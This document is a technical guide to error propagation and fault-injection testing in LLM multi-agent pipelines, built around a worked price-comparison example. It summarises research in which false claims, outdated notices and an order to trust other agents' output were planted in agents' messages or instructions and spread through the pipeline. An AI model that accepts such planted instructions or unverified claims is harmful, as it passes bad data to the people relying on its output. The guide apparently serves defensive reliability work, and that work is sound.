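*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a Gradient Institute report, describes a similar case. A forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units", and the purchasing, production and shipping agents all act on the wrong figure. The report argues that agents typically accept each other's output without the quick plausibility check a person might make. Agents may also reinforce a claim by agreeing with it, even if none of them had much confidence in it at first. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake, so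 their agreement is weak evidence. The report's cases are illustrations, so they don't establish how often any of this happens.

### A model of how an error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a group of agents as a graph and follow one false claim through it. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. The probability that agent i has adopted it by round t is s_i(t), which changes as follows:

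s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏ (1 − β × s_j(t))]

The product ∏ covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. β is the chance that one of these agents passes the claim on in a given round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops a claim it had adopted. The first part of the equation accounts for agents that keep the claim, and the second for agents that newly adopt it.

In this model, an agent is more likely to adopt a claim when more sources repeat it. If β, the probability of adopting the claim from one source, is 0.4, the probability rises to 1 − 0.6² = 64% with two sources and 78% with three. The model treats each source as a separate chance of adoption, even if all three repeat the same original mistake.

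While few agents have adopted the claim, the equation simplifies to

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] × s(t)

where A is a table of which agents read which, and I is the identity matrix. The error then grows if

β × ρ(A) > δ

The early risk criterion depends on the spectral radius, ρ(A), which measures how strongly the links between agents feed back into each other. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another, and 2 for a central agent that exchanges messages with four others. If agents drop a false claim 20% of the time, the claim spreads in the fully connected group once β, the chance of it passing across a link, exceeds 5%, and in the centralised group once β exceeds 10%.

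#### Where the model falls short

In a one-way chain, no message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero and the criterion predicts no growth. Yet in the researchers' own test of a chain, the false claim reached 92% of the agents. The criterion detects errors that feedback loops amplify, but an error can spread down a chain without amplification if each agent passes it on. The price pipeline runs one way from research to ranking to writing, so a team relying on the criterion would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

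The tests behind the fitted values were also quite artificial. Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted an agent as having adopted it if it appeared in the agent's output. A meaningless codeword gives agents nothing to check or correct, which may explain why the fitted δ was never above 0.025. The model had two adjustable values to fit only four points per curve, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. On records of false claims planted in real tasks, the typical gap between predicted and observed adoption rose from 3–7 percentage points to about 17.

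The researchers call the criterion a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated predictor. The equation still helps show that a safeguard can work by making agents less likely to pass on an error (β) or more likely to drop one (δ).

### Plant one error and follow it

In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice in one agent's instructions and ran groups of three or four agents in six frameworks. By the end, every agent had adopted the error in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% had in the sixth, LangChain. Some groups included a reviewer agent, but this did not reliably stop the error.

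This is close to a worst case, because agents normally follow their instructions. When the researchers sent a false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final output, although it did so in 47% of runs for one combination of framework and task. When they worded the message to sound authoritative, the claim reached the final output in 77–100% of runs in five frameworks and 32–52% in CrewAI. The misread price is somewhere in between, because it isn't worded to persuade but arrives where the ranking agent expects a price.

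In the two frameworks with a central agent, an error that began with that agent reached every agent, while an error that began with an ordinary worker reached only 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. A wrong currency in the price pipeline's original plan is therefore likely to do more damage than one misread price, so the orchestrator's output deserves the most careful checks.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. They cite a rise in contaminated work from 1.0 rounds when they intervened at step 2 to 3.9 rounds when they intervened at step 6. But this measure counts work done before the correction, so it would rise even if agents accepted every correction immediately. It shows that late corrections leave more contaminated work to fix, but it doesn't show that agents resist them.

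### Measure how each agent responds

Agents handle errors differently, and using a single β for all of them hides useful differences. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), a method that measures each agent separately. REPA runs the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. A judge model then scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output changed, for four kinds of error, including wrong facts and invented content.

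From these scores, REPA fits two relationships for each agent:

change in input = A × (planted error and changes in upstream outputs)

change in output = M × change in input

A describes how errors reach the agent, and M describes how it responds. With only one kind of error, M is a single number. An M of 0.5 halves the change, and an M of 1.2 increases it by 20%.

Suppose M is 0.9 for the research agent, 1.2 for the ranking agent and 0.5 for the writing agent, and each agent passes its whole output to the next. A change of 0.8 in the research agent's input becomes a change of 0.8 × 0.9 × 1.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.43 in the recommendation. If an error can reach the final agent by several routes, REPA adds the contributions from each route. With four kinds of error, A and M become matrices, which also capture one kind of error leading to another.

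Yu and colleagues tested this with three Qwen models and six workflows, including a sequence, a debate and a hierarchy. They compared the predicted and measured effects on the final output. The table shows averages over the three models.

| Method | Rank correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| REPA | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Direct regression from planted error to final output | 0.47 | 0.25 |

REPA is much better at ranking situations by how vulnerable they are but hardly better at predicting the size of the effect, so it can help a team decide which agent to protect first but not estimate how wrong the final answer will be. The scores also depend on the judge. In a separate check, the chosen judge agreed well with two stronger models about wrong facts (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well about invented content (0.60). That check did not cover the scores used for the predictions.

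In the same study, an error in one agent's input lowered final accuracy by about 2–4 percentage points on average, compared with 16–27 points when the error reached every agent that read the shared input. A wrong exchange rate sent to all four research agents would be a shared error.

REPA also helped Yu and colleagues choose where to add evidence. Giving retrieved documents to one selected agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and used 16% more tokens. Giving them to every agent was about as accurate on two of the three models and more accurate on the third, but giving them to one agent used only 55–60% as many tokens. The researchers took about 100 measurements per agent, so the method suits pipelines with fixed roles better than those whose orchestrator invents new roles for each task.

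### When later agents correct errors

Passing work through more agents can also reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw all the earlier answers and wrote a new one. In the three-agent chains, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last.

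The researchers also matched individual claims between one answer and the next.

| What the next agent did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected an unsupported claim | 35.2% |
| Kept it | 21.3% |
| Weakened it | 19.4% |
| Deleted a claim | 11.4% |
| Amplified an unsupported claim | 7.3% |
| Spoiled or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| Turned a claim into a different one | 1.6% |

Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, so part of the lower error score came from agents removing or damaging good content. A single agent with retrieved documents was more accurate than the chain, scoring about 0.80–0.82.

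The improvement in the main comparison could also partly reflect a difference between the models, because GPT-5.3 always came first and Llama 3 always came last in the three-agent chains. When the researchers varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 as the last agent, compared with about 0.42 as the first. Revision therefore seems to help, but probably by less than the main result suggests.

These findings conflict less with those of Xie and colleagues than they appear to. A model can compare a claim about photosynthesis with what it learned in training. When Yu and colleagues gave an error to only one agent, the others still had clean input. The agents that received an outdated notice in their instructions probably had little to check it against. The ranking agent in the price pipeline is in a similar position, because this week's price isn't in its model's training data and it never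 sees the supplier's page. Adding another agent with the same information is unlikely to help, but giving an agent access to the source might.

### What the factor of 17 measures

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study led by Google researchers, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and agent architectures. They report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when an orchestrator coordinates them. The 17.2 figure does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers.

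The factor of 17 estimates the extra computation caused by coordination failures, based on the number of tokens in the agents' records. Wrong answers increased much less. Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and independent teams on 37.0%, so the failure rate rose from 53.4% to 63.0%, a factor of about 1.2. It could not have risen by a factor of 17, because even a team that failed every task would have less than twice the single agent's failure rate.

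*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the factor of 17.2 as error amplification, but its own theorem rules out that reading. The paper proves that if agents work on separate parts and their errors are independent, n agents can raise the probability of failure at most n-fold. Kim and colleagues used no more than four agents, so under those conditions the probability could rise at most fourfold.

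The factor also did not significantly predict how well a system performed after controlling for other measures, such as efficiency. Adding an orchestrator raised performance by 81% on financial analysis but lowered it by 50% on a planning game. Systems with an orchestrator used 285% more tokens than a single agent, while independent teams used 58% more. These results do not justify adding an orchestrator just to contain errors.

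### Compare the safeguards

The price pipeline could use five kinds of safeguard. The costs are for one buyer's request, which normally needs 25 model calls.

| Safeguard | In the price pipeline | Extra work | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured output | Separate fields for price, unit, quantity, date and page | Almost none | A wrong value in the right field |
| Check against the source | Code looks for the price and unit on the supplier's page | Four page requests | An outdated page |
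| Independent reviewer | Another model reads the page and extracts the price again | At least four model calls | Mistakes that both models make |
| Provenance | Each claim carries a record of where it came from and who used it | Storage, and model calls to split up free text | Claims with a wrong source |
| Limits on shared memory | Agents can save only checked prices, with an expiry date | One check for each saved price | A wrong price that passed the check |

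#### Use structure to make checks possible

When the unit has its own field, code can compare the price with last week's. If last week's price was $0.41 per unit, a rule that flags tenfold changes would catch a price of $40 without using a model. Structured messages alone offer less protection. The agents in MetaGPT, one of the frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, pass each other staged documents such as requirements and designs, but the planted error reached all of them. No experiment described here tested strict output fields on their own.

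#### Give reviewers the source

A reviewer that reads only the other agents' messages sees the same wrong price repeated several times. The reviewer should instead receive the claimed price and the supplier's page, without the ranking agent's conclusion. If several reviewers vote, each should vote without seeing the others' choices, because Reid and colleagues warn that visible votes pressure agents to conform.

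#### Trace each claim's ancestry

The protective layer that Xie and colleagues built combines provenance with checks. It sits between agents and handles each message in four steps:

1. A model splits the message into individual claims.
2. A small language model compares each claim with those the layer has already confirmed. It accepts claims that follow from them, rejects claims that contradict them and marks the rest as uncertain.
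3. The lightest mode passes on uncertain claims with a warning. The balanced mode verifies those from influential agents, and the strict mode verifies all of them.
4. The layer returns rejected claims to the sender with the conflicting evidence. After a set number of failed rewrites, it removes claims that are still contradicted and passes on those that are merely uncertain with a warning.

The researchers planted false claims in three frameworks and compared the layer with other methods.

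| Method | Final output free of the error | Usable output free of the error | Tokens per usable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Claim tracing, lightest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Claim tracing, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Claim tracing, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
| Guardrail that blocks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| Rules on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |

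The last two methods often avoided the error by stopping the agents from finishing, so a team should measure usable results as well as blocked errors. The strict mode gained five percentage points over the lightest mode and used 2.7 times as many tokens.

The paper claims that the layer prevents final infection in at least 89% of runs, which is the average for its lightest mode. In the worst combination of framework and attack, only 58% of final outputs were free of the error. The layer also checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A team whose sources cover its tasks less well can expect weaker protection.

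Blocking was essential. When the layer checked claims but did not block them, only 3.1% of final outputs were free of the error, compared with 2.2% without any protection, and the runs used nearly five times as many tokens. The choice of checker also mattered. Of the claims that people had labelled unsupported, GPT-4o-mini accepted 20.5%, while the small language model accepted 2.3%.

Provenance can also be used without calling a model. Counting distinct sources instead of mentions would show that all three appearances of the $40 price came from one source. If someone later discovers that the price is wrong, the record shows which recommendations used it.

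#### Keep unconfirmed claims out of shared memory

The tracing layer keeps uncertain claims out of its confirmed record, which makes it harder for a wrong price to persist from one run to the next. But if a false claim gets confirmed, the layer will start rejecting correct claims that contradict it. Confirmed prices should therefore expire, and a fresh check of the supplier's page should be able to overrule them.

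For the price pipeline, it makes sense to start by putting every price in structured fields and checking its source in code. A reviewer model could then look only at prices that fail a check or would change the ranking.

### Rejected work becomes extra load

When a checker rejects a result, an agent usually has to redo the work. Suppose each research session makes two model calls and five searches, and a reviewer model checks every result with one call and rejects 30%. The orchestrator delegates each rejected task once more, and the reviewer checks the new result too.

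| Load per minute | No reviewer | Reviewer accepts everything | Reviewer sends back 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research sessions | 40 | 40 | 52 |
| Searches | 200 | 200 | 260 |
| Model calls | 250 | 290 | 326 |

The search tool can handle 400 searches a minute, so it is not overloaded, but a model server with a capacity of 300 calls a minute now is. The reviewer accounts for 52 of the 76 additional calls, and the repeated research accounts for the other 24. Each buyer's request now needs an average of 32.6 model calls, up from 25, so the pipeline can accept only nine requests a minute instead of twelve.

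Buyers also wait longer. With four research results per request, the chance that the reviewer rejects at least one is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%. Most requests therefore need a second research session, which normally takes another two minutes. If the model server is slow and sessions take five minutes, the second one cannot finish within the seven minutes allowed for research.

#### When overload and wrong results feed each other

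The 30% rate may rise when the search tool is overloaded, because the tool can return incomplete results, leading the reviewer to reject more work and trigger more searches. If the reviewer rejected everything, repeating each task once would raise the load to 400 searches a minute, the tool's full capacity, and repeating it twice would raise the load to 600. This feedback could in principle sustain a metastable failure even if no call timed out, though none of these studies tested it.

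A faulty check could start the same loop. If a supplier redesigns its website and the source check can no longer find the price, it will reject every result for that supplier, no matter how many times an agent repeats the work.

#### Limit corrections like retries

The 12 repeated sessions a minute make 60 searches, three times the pipeline's retry budget of 20. The harness should count repeated delegations as retries, in which case the budget covers only four of those sessions.

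Sending back only the disputed price adds less load. If a correction takes one search and one model call, the same 12 rejections add 12 searches a minute, which fits within the budget. If code did the checks instead of a reviewer model, the total would be 262 model calls a minute, well below the server's capacity.

The harness should request at most one correction per price. If the second result also fails, it can mark the price as unconfirmed and let the ranking agent continue without it. If the share of rejected results jumps, the harness should stop sending work back and alert an operator, because the fault is probably in the search tool or the checker.

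## Test the pipeline with injected faults

A team cannot tell from a pipeline's design alone whether its deadlines, retry limits and content checks work together. Fault injection can test this by deliberately causing a failure to observe how the system responds. Netflix pioneered a form of it called chaos engineering, in which engineers introduce failures into live systems or close replicas of them. Owotogbe (2025), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering*, proposed applying this method to groups of agents. The paper was a plan for doctoral research and included no experiments on agents, but several research groups have since built and used such tests.

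### State what should stay true

Before causing a fault, the team should write down what the pipeline must still do. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends acceptance criteria for each failure scenario. They should cover which fallback starts, how much worse the results may become and how long recovery may take. For the price pipeline, the rules could be:

- The buyer receives a recommendation or a clear refusal within 15 minutes.
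- No supplier receives the same order twice.
- Every price matches the supplier's page or carries a label such as "last week's price".
- The recommendation names any supplier whose price is missing.
- Search attempts exceed the number of searches by at most 10%.

Code should check these rules where possible. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on simulated tasks such as booking flights, and used code to check whether the right passenger had a confirmed reservation at the end.

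### Choose where to inject the fault

A pipeline has three kinds of boundary where a test program can change what passes through.

| Boundary | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Agent to agent | The ranking agent never receives one of the prices |
| Agent to model | The model's answer breaks off after 30% of its text |
| Agent to tool | The search tool returns last month's page |

The injector's position determines which retry layers the test covers. If it sits between the client library and the model provider, the library will retry an injected server error. If it sits above the library, the error goes straight to the harness and the test skips those retries.

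Injecting faults deep in the network is less useful. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 3,600 tests with low-level faults such as lost or damaged packets, and 36% produced none of the symptoms they tracked. Duplicate packets did not directly produce duplicate messages, because network software removes them, but duplicates caused by retries always did. A team that wants to test duplicate messages should therefore duplicate the message itself.

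The result also depends on when the fault occurs. In Zhou and colleagues' website administration tasks, one model lost a tool result partway through each of 110 runs. In 82 of them, the agent later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs without another table all failed. When the same fault removed the final message with the evidence, all 110 matched runs failed because the agents made no further tool calls.

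### Compare matched runs

Each faulty run needs a matching run with the same request, model and settings but no fault. Both runs should pass through the injector, in case the injector changes the result. Iannillo and colleagues included a "null" fault for this purpose, which passes on every tool response unchanged. Their injector also uses a fixed random seed, so a team can repeat the same schedule of faults after changing the pipeline.

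The team should then check the log to confirm that the fault occurred. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, 318 of the 16,200 runs meant to include a fault never received it. Counting them as tests of the fault would have distorted the results.

One successful run without a fault is a weak baseline, because an agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran each task once without faults and measured how many of the successful tasks still succeeded with a fault. Suppose an agent completes a task 70% of the time. If it succeeds in the first run, it still has a 30% chance of failing in the second, even if the injected fault has no effect, and that failure would be counted as caused by the fault.

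This may have affected their results for Camel, a pair of agents that completed 33–38% of its shopping tasks even without injected faults. When the researchers changed its tool calls, Camel corrected every fault it responded to, but only 68–82% of those tasks succeeded. Some of the remaining failures may be ordinary variation, and repeating each request without a fault would show how many.

### Calculate how many runs to make

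Suppose the pipeline succeeds with probability p₁ without the fault and p₂ with it. The number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)². It corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For rates of 90% and 80%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 197 runs per condition, or about 400 in total.

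| Success without the fault | Success with the fault | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 17 |
| 90% | 70% | 59 |
| 90% | 80% | 197 |
| 90% | 85% | 683 |

If a fault lowers a pipeline's success rate from 90% to 80%, there is a 25% chance that a test with only 20 runs per condition will show no drop. For the price pipeline, 400 runs take about 10,000 model calls and 8,000 searches.

Comparing matched pairs can reduce this number, because some requests fail with or without the fault. In the best case, where the fault never turns a failure into a success, about 80 pairs are enough. The runs should cover many different requests, since a fault may affect only some of them. Running 20 requests ten times each gives less information about new requests than running 200 different ones once.

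*ReliabilityBench* shows the danger of small samples. Gupta tested single agents on 20 tasks, with 80 runs for each type of tool fault. The agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial responses and 75 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but a gap of four runs could easily be chance. The paper's comparison of two agent designs calls for the same caution. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and one that also reflected on its failures recovered from 35 of 52.

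When a rule must never be broken, such as a ban on duplicate orders, a single violation proves that a defect exists, but 200 runs without one show only, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below about 1.5% (3 divided by 200).

AWS advises teams to block a release if its results on failure-handling tests get worse, and to run fault experiments at least monthly. Teams could run a short set of tests for the fixed rules before every release and the larger comparisons of success rates once a month.

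### List the faults worth injecting

The table gives one test for each common kind of fault.

| Fault | In the price pipeline | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A search takes 12 seconds | The harness stops waiting after 10 and retries within its budget |
| Loss | One research agent's result disappears | The orchestrator continues at the deadline with three prices |
| Duplication | The supplier receives an order request twice | The supplier's system places one order |
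| Rate limit | The model server refuses calls for 30 seconds | The harness waits as instructed if the deadline allows |
| Partial or malformed result | A price arrives without its unit | The harness rejects it and requests one correction |
| Stale data | The search tool returns last month's page | The date check fails, and the price carries a warning |
| Plausible wrong content | A price per hundred appears as a price per unit | The source check finds the mismatch |
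| Lost memory | The orchestrator's conversation loses the buyer's budget | The harness supplies it again from the original request |
| Circular messages | The ranking agent keeps returning one price for checking | A counter stops the cycle |

Teams should test their pipelines with poor data as well as outages. The agents that Mazumder and Lia tested passed about 90% of scenarios with faults in running a tool, but fewer than half of the scenarios with poor data.

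Code can inject most of these faults directly, for example by deleting a field or multiplying a price by 100. For faults that depend on meaning, Jia and colleagues had a small model rewrite an agent's output so that it remained plausible but contained an error.

#### Combine faults after testing them separately

Once each fault gives a clear result on its own, the team can test faults in combination. Nine faults form 36 pairs, and testing each pair 200 times would take 7,200 runs, so it makes sense to choose faults that are likely to occur together. For instance, a search outage could coincide with a low quota at the backup provider.

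It is also useful to inject a fault that affects the remedy, because a remedy can look completely reliable when only the original message is damaged. Zhou and colleagues tested a workflow that checks incoming evidence and requests a new copy if something is wrong. All 18 runs succeeded when the fault damaged only the first message, and all 18 failed when it also damaged the replacements.

### Linear and iterative workflows

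*MAS-FIRE* has 15 fault types, including impossible plans, lost memory, invented facts and repeated messages. Jia and colleagues inject them by changing prompts, rewriting agents' responses or redirecting messages. They tested three systems with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code by passing work along a mostly linear sequence of agents. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent can send a faulty answer back for correction. The table shows the share of previously successful tasks that still succeeded with faults injected.

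| Injected fault | MetaGPT (linear) | Table-Critic (iterative) |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that cannot work | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| An agent with conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague user instructions | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| An order to trust another agent's output | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

The paper overstates its evidence when it claims that iterative designs neutralise over 40% of the faults that cause linear workflows to collapse. The two systems did different tasks, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the workflow from that of the task. The largest gaps are probably too big to be due to chance, but a proper test would give both workflows the same tasks.

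The last row includes a fairer comparison, because both models ran the same system. The researchers told the judge agent to accept the other agent's answers without checking, then planted errors in those answers. GPT-5 usually obeyed, while DeepSeek-V3 often checked anyway. A model that follows instructions better can therefore do worse when an instruction is wrong. In the price pipeline, telling the ranking agent to treat all research results as verified could have the same effect.

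Repeated, circular and misdirected messages did little harm to MetaGPT, which still completed over 93% of the tasks it had completed without them. Its ordinary code filters them out before they reach an agent. The researchers could not inject these faults into the other two systems, so the result shows only that the filtering worked in MetaGPT.

### Faults in the model's responses

Tan, Sun and colleagues introduced AgentChaos in 2026. It changes model responses as they arrive over the network, without changing the agent's code. According to IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, its six main faults are errors, timeouts, empty responses, truncated responses, garbled characters and wrong formats. Each can affect text or tool calls, and can occur once, on the first three calls, at random on 30% of calls, or on every call. That gives 48 combinations. Another 17 tests vary the fault's position or combine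 several effects, for 65 in total.

AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* reports how far these faults lowered success on a set of programming problems, in percentage points.

| Model | MapCoder, a pipeline | MAD, a debate | AutoGen, a conversation | EvoMAC, a team that revises its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
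| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

MapCoder's pipeline was much more fragile than the other systems with all four models. The order of the other three systems changed with the model. EvoMAC, for example, was the most robust with Claude and the second least robust with GPT-5.2. The project page claims that the ranking is identical for all four models and that architecture determines robustness, but its own numbers support only the narrower conclusion about MapCoder.

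These averages also combine faults that occur once with faults that affect every call, so they do not predict how far a system's success rate would fall in daily use. They are mainly useful for comparing faults. Truncated responses did more damage than any other fault, including server errors and timeouts, which systems often detect and retry. A truncated answer can look complete to the next agent. Attempts to identify the fault afterwards were right in only 4.3% of truncation cases.

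### Lost and damaged messages between agents

Zhou and colleagues' study is the largest of these, with more than 29,000 runs. It used 100 tasks, three models and three ways of connecting agents, and repeated each combination three times. The tasks included online shopping, website administration and software repair. The researchers dropped, delayed, replaced or damaged messages between agents, or removed part of the content.

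Of the 15,882 runs that received a fault in the main experiment, 80.2% failed. Many of these failures were visible immediately because a message was missing. Others were silent failures, in which the workflow accepted the faulty message, continued and failed later. Silent failures made up 20.7% of the 8,335 failures with complete records, but the share depended heavily on the type of fault.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
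|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Wrong content | 26.3% |
| An old message instead of the new one | 10.0% |
| Lost request for work | 2.3% |
| Lost or late evidence | 0% |

In one run, a message lacked three required evidence fields but was still valid in form. The checking agent accepted it, and the final answer matched the expected one, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence never arrived. This strict definition raises the failure rate, but it suits pipelines whose users need to know where an answer came from. The closest equivalent in the price pipeline is a price without a unit.

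#### Why a second path helped

How the agents were connected affected success more than which model they used. In runs with a fault, the sequential workflow, where each agent passes its result to the next, succeeded 3.3% of the time, and the hierarchical one, with a supervisor and a worker, 3.2%. A third workflow, which the paper calls flat, succeeded in 53.0% of these runs.

The flat workflow is the sequential one with an extra connection that sends the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent. This extra copy bypassed the injector, so the workflow could still succeed if the normal message was lost. When the evidence message was lost, the flat workflow succeeded about 67 percentage points more often than the others. When the fault came before the worker had produced any evidence, the difference was less than one point.

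The result therefore supports giving important information a second path more than it supports flat workflows in general. An earlier experiment found the opposite ranking. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in agents' responses and found that hierarchical systems lost 5.5% of their performance, while two other structures lost 10.5% and 23.7%. In their hierarchy, two of the agents below the leader also exchange messages with each other, which may have helped them correct mistakes. Engineers can therefore predict little about how well a pipeline will withstand faults from knowing only that it is hierarchical.

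The very low success rates also come from workflows without much protection. In a smaller test, resending messages and ignoring duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% for lost and duplicate messages. These measures hardly helped with faulty evidence, because the agent needed a fresh result from the source rather than a second copy of the same wrong evidence. When part of the evidence was missing, checking it and fetching it again raised success from 55.6% to 100%.

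### Measure more than task success

A pipeline can complete its task despite serious problems. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, the flat workflow completed its task in every faulty run, but an agent had accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of those runs. A test should therefore record at least five measures besides task completion.

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Attempts per call (the amplification factor) | Count the attempts that reach the tool |
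| Duplicate actions | Check the outside service's own records |
| Time and tokens | Compare the whole run with its matched run |
| How far the fault travelled | Count the later agents whose output contains or depends on the error |
| Whether the answer admits the gap | Check that the recommendation names missing or doubtful data |

A planted error is easier to follow through the pipeline if it is an unusual price, such as $41.37. The team can search every later message for that price, then check whether the supplier's ranking also changed.

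Jia and colleagues separate recovery into three rates: how often the system responded to a fault, how often the response corrected it, and how often the task then succeeded. These rates help locate a weakness. If the harness detects a missing price but never obtains it, the team needs a better fallback. If the harness obtains the price but the recommendation arrives too late, the problem is more likely the deadline budget.

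#### Use traces to find where two runs diverge

A trace is a timed record of each step in a run and how the steps connect. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that records traces and injects faults at all three boundaries. Developers mark the points they want to observe in an existing pipeline. The tool labels the injected fault inside the normal record of the affected step, so an engineer can compare the faulty and fault-free traces to find where they first differ.

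The researchers used it to delay a single step by one second in ChatDev, a group of agents that writes software. They ran 30 tasks five times under each condition. Delaying a model call lengthened the run by an average of 48.1 seconds and a median of 13.9 seconds. Delaying a message between agents lengthened it by an average of 59.2 seconds and a median of 6.6 seconds.

The researchers interpret the extra time as a small delay spreading through later steps. However, ChatDev can take a different route on each run, and the study does not report how much fault-free runs vary in duration, so some or all of the extra time may be ordinary variation. In the researchers' simple two-agent example, a one-second delay added only 1.05 to 1.3 seconds on average.

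Teams can also use traces from these tests to practise diagnosis. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 traces from five systems, with the labels of the injected faults removed. A team could remove the labels from its own traces and check whether its engineers can find each fault.

### What such tests miss

The published tests use small sets of tasks, and results from one kind of task may not apply to another. In Zhou and colleagues' flat workflow, wrong content caused 99.6% of online shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software repair runs. Missing content caused 53.0% of the shopping runs and 100% of the repair runs to fail. A team should therefore test with its own past requests, including unusual ones, and add the faults from each real incident to the tests.

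Most experiments also inject one kind of fault at a time, whereas many of the metastable failures in public outage reports had several triggers. AgentChaos does test combined faults, which lowered MapCoder's success by up to 86 percentage points, compared with a maximum of 62 for faults that affected every model call. But its combinations affect only the model responses within one task, and don't include a simultaneous failure of a tool that several pipelines share.

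The largest gap in these tests is that they have almost no competing traffic. Suppose the search tool fails while the team tests a single request, and the pipeline makes three attempts at each of its 20 searches. The tool receives 60 attempts, far below its normal capacity of 400 a minute, so the test does not overload it. At the usual ten requests a minute, the same behaviour would produce 600 attempts a minute, more than the tool can handle.

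## Test whether the pipeline recovers from overload

An ordinary load test includes the competing traffic that single-request tests lack, but it usually measures only how much load a system can carry. A system in the vulnerable state passes such a test, as the server in the cache-driven collapse would have before its ten-minute surge. A test for metastability therefore has to raise the load, lower it again and measure whether the system recovers.

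### Apply a pulse, then hold

The test has five steps:

1. Measure capacity by raising the load until a component can no longer keep up.
2. Run at normal load until the number of open sessions is steady.
3. Apply a pulse, which can be extra requests or a temporary loss of capacity.
4. Return to exactly the earlier conditions.
5. Hold them long enough for a healthy system to recover, and compare the result with a run that had the same arrivals but no pulse.

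*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro et al., 2025) gives a small example from Amazon Web Services. A simulated server can handle 10 requests a second. Its client normally sends 5 a second, waits five seconds for each answer and retries up to five times. The test runs at 5 requests a second for five minutes, at 15 for ten minutes, and at 5 again for half an hour. The server recovers if its queue holds up to 35 requests, but never recovers if the queue holds up to 150. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, three times the client's timeout, while a full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds. Both versions would pass a load test that stayed at 5 requests a second.

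The hold has to be longer than the time a system without any feedback would need, which is

backlog ÷ (capacity − normal load)

If a pulse leaves 80 requests waiting and the system can process two requests a minute beyond its normal traffic, recovery takes 40 minutes even without retries. A test that ends after 20 minutes cannot distinguish slow recovery from a metastable failure.

The team should also set the pass criterion in advance, because it is easy to call a slight improvement a success afterwards. Lu and colleagues divide each run into 20-minute windows. They call a window degraded if the median wait for the first token exceeds five seconds, the median session waits over five minutes to start, or at least a quarter of new sessions never start. A run is "trapped" if its last two windows are degraded, improve by less than 25%, and have a cache hit rate at least ten percentage points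 below the rate before the surge. If the cache still works but service does not improve, the run is "overloaded", and if service improves, it is "recovering". These labels help with diagnosis because an overloaded system needs more capacity or less work, and a trapped one also needs something to break the feedback.

### Choose the right kind of load

The result depends on what makes the test program send its next request. *Open Versus Closed* (Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter, 2006) distinguishes three models.

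| Load | What starts a new request | Open sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | One of a fixed number of users receives an answer and sends the next request | Fixed |
| Open | A new user arrives, sends one request and leaves | Can keep growing |
| Partly open | New users keep arriving, and each sends a series of requests, waiting for every answer | Can keep growing |

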